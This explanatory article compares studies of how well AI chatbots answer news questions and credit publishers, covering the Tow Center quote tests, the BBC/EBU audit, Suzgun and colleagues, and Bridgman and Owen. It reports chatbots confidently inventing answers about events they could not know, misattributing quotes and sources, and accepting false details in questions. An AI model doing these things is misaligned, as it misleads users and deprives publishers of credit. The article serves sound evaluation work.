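The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more correct answers than their free counterparts, but they also had higher error rates. This was mainly because they gave definite wrong answers when they could have declined to answer.

### Why 153 and 134 errors are hard to compare

ChatGPT's errors fell from 153 in the 2024 test to 134 in the 2025 test, but the Tow Center changed its scoring in between. In 2024, a fully correct answer needed the right publisher, date and web address. In 2025, it needed the right article, publisher and web address, so a wrong date no longer counted against it. The researchers also added a label, "correct but incomplete", for answers that got some details right and left others out. The 134 errors presumably include only answers labelled partially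 or completely incorrect.

| ChatGPT's reply | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|
| Right article, publisher and link, wrong date | Partly correct | Correct |
| Right article, publisher and date, no link | Partly correct | Correct but incomplete |
| Right publisher, wrong article, date and link | Partly correct | Partially incorrect |

All three replies would be among the 153 errors under the 2024 rules, but only the last would be an error in 2025. ChatGPT gave at least one real answer of the second kind, in which it identified a San Francisco Chronicle article and its publisher but gave no web address. The Tow Center still described this as a correct identification.

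Even with identical scoring, the fall of 9.5 percentage points could be due to chance. The margin of error is about 9 points if the answers were independent, or 12 if answers about the same publisher had a correlation of 0.1. The rise in hedged answers from seven to 15 is also within the margin of error. In both tests, though, ChatGPT got most of the quotes wrong and seldom showed doubt.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the quote test on 2026 models. CJR's list of the researchers' articles, which runs to late October 2026, includes pieces on AI browsers, chatbot memory and licensing deals, but no new version of the test. Later evidence comes from tests of other tasks, mostly answering ordinary questions about the news.

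### Ordinary news questions

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two public media organisations in 18 countries asked the free version of each assistant 30 questions based on real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Most translated the questions into their own language. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers on five criteria, including accuracy and sourcing, as having no, some or significant issues.

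The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including claims that the cited page did not support, missing sources, and false or unverifiable statements about where information came from. ChatGPT's rate was 24%. Gemini, at 72%, accounts for much of the overall figure, and the other three assistants together had a rate of about 18%.

Some of ChatGPT's errors resemble those in the Tow Center's test. In late May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, it told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that he was the current pope. One of its two sources was the Wikipedia article about Yle. In another answer, it attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited named the right speaker, so the error arose when the model wrote the answer, not in the search. The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) also lists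 misattributing syndicated content as a type of failure, the problem MIT Technology Review had in 2024.

ChatGPT's 24% is far below its 76.5% error rate in the first quote test, but probably not because ChatGPT improved. It ran on a version of GPT-4o both times, and crediting a source is easier in an ordinary answer than when tracing a quote. The 24% also leaves out minor sourcing problems. The conditions were fairly favourable too, because the testers asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally blocked AI crawlers lifted their blocks for the test. The results are therefore little guide to how ChatGPT treats a publisher that blocks its crawlers.

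Two rounds of BBC testing provide better evidence of change. The BBC ran a similar test in December 2024, weeks after the Tow Center's. Between then and mid-2025, the share of answers in the BBC's tests with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% across the four assistants. The share of ChatGPT's answers with significant sourcing problems fell to between 10% and 15%, but its accuracy did not improve. The improvement is uncertain because the second round had only 237 BBC answers, about 60 per assistant, and the BBC had switched from ChatGPT's Enterprise version to the free one.

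### Correct answers that leave out the publisher

By early 2026, chatbots with web search had become quite good at answering questions about the day's news. Suzgun and colleagues produced 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC articles in six languages and put them to six models over 14 days in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the right answer 85.0% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so 95.6% of the time. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average when the team removed the five answer options in a one-day comparison in April.

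GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its responses, partly because the prompt told the models to cite their sources. It cited the BBC in only 0.2% of responses, or about four of 2,100, although every question came from a BBC story.

These answers may have been correctly attributed. If the BBC and a news agency both report how many people a flood displaced, a model can take the number from the agency and link to the agency, and both the answer and the citation will be correct. The BBC then gets no credit and no visit. This is fair if the agency did its own reporting, but less fair if it rewrote the BBC's story. Suzgun and colleagues accepted a correct answer whatever its source, so their accuracy scores do not distinguish between these cases. The Tow Center's test could distinguish between them because each quote had a single original publisher.

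The BBC's own policy may explain much of its absence. It restricts AI crawlers in its robots.txt and has threatened legal action against AI companies that take its content without permission. Suzgun and colleagues note that companies that respect these restrictions will tend to cite the BBC less. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its responses, which they suggest may reflect looser crawling rather than better search. GPT-5's 0.2% citation rate could therefore mean that OpenAI was complying with the BBC's policy.

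Suzgun and colleagues attributed 71.5% of 1,497 errors across all six models to retrieval. In 38.8% of the errors, the search found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it found a page on the same topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the models answered from English-language sources that said 10–12%. ChatGPT may have made a similar mistake in 2024 when it credited the Orlando Sentinel's letter to a Time article on a related subject. The percentages are approximate because the three AI models that classified the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of them.

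Canadian publishers fared somewhat better than the BBC in a separate test, but still got little credit. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested a cheaper model from each of four companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. With web search on, they asked the models about 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets had published that February. When the question only described the topic, ChatGPT's answer covered some of the article's distinctive reporting 54% of the time, but linked to a Canadian news site only 29% of the time. Depending on the model, 1% to 16% of these answers named the outlet.

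When the question included the outlet's name and a request for citations, ChatGPT linked to a Canadian news site in 59% of answers and named the outlet in 86%. Bridgman and Owen conclude that the lack of credit is a design choice, since the models can give credit when asked. The increase in links supports their conclusion, but the 86% is weaker evidence because the user had already supplied the name. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT had to find the name itself.

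### Admitting ignorance

Later tests mostly confirm that chatbots seldom admit they don't know something, but the models differ a great deal. In the EBU study, the four assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. Most of the questions had answers that a search could find, so a low refusal rate is a fault only if the assistants also try to answer when they lack good information, which the EBU reports they do.

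Bridgman and Owen tested this more directly. They turned web search off and asked about Canadian news stories from after each model's training data ended, so the model could not have read about them. GPT-5-mini gave substantive answers on 72% of these stories, and 69% of those answers were inaccurate. When asked about Calgary's water crisis of June 2024, which a burst water main caused, it described flash floods overwhelming the storm drains. OpenAI's more capable flagship model gave substantive answers on only 24% of the stories, and Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 7%. Such large differences suggest that developers have considerable control over how often a model guesses.

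Chatbots can also miss false details in a question. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each question about a real event, for instance by attributing a statistic to the wrong think tank. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The questions were designed to mislead, so GPT-5 probably accepts ordinary users' mistakes less often.

A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had a more favourable result. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots did better than four search engines on 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. A well-known propaganda claim may be easier to catch because other sites have already rebutted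 it. Few pages will correct a detail that a researcher has just altered or identify an obscure quote.

In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, assessed answers to 22 questions on five criteria, one of which covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and credits good sources. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation on the most sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed policy changes, and they credited sources inconsistently.

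### Do licensing deals bring more citations?

The Tow Center's second test again found no consistent benefit from licensing deals. Time had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner, Hearst, also had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, yet Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of the Tribune's ten articles. As in the first test, chance could account for such differences. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, said that the AI companies intended to present partners' content accurately but had not committed to 100% accuracy.

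A much larger dataset suggests that ChatGPT does cite partners more often. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* that news pages from publishers with OpenAI deals received an average of 10.2 ChatGPT citations each in June 2026, compared with 6.9 for pages from publishers without one. The figures come from two companies, Press Ranger and OtterlyAI, which matched 129.3 million citations from seven AI platforms to known licensing deals. Both have a commercial interest in the subject, since Press Ranger distributes press releases and OtterlyAI sells tools for monitoring how often AI systems cite a company. They did not publish how they chose the unlicensed publishers for comparison.

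The difference is a correlation, and OpenAI's choice of partners could explain it. OpenAI has mostly signed well-known English-language publishers, which ChatGPT might have cited often anyway. Yang found in 2025 that a small number of outlets received a large share of AI search tools' news citations. But publishers with Google deals did slightly worse than unlicensed ones in Google's AI Overviews, and Perplexity's partners did about as well as other publishers on Perplexity. If prominence fully explained the difference, those partners should have had an advantage too, provided they were equally well known.

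The averages also cover only pages that received at least one citation. If ChatGPT cited one of a publisher's 1,000 articles 20 times and ignored the rest, the publisher's average would be 20. Product reviews, buying guides and best-of lists received 46.9% of the citations to licensed publishers, so the average may reveal little about how ChatGPT treats original reporting.

Press Ranger and OtterlyAI counted citations without checking whether they were correct. In 2024, ChatGPT wrongly named Time as the source of a letter published in the Orlando Sentinel. A count like theirs would have recorded a link to the Time article as another citation for a publisher with an OpenAI deal.
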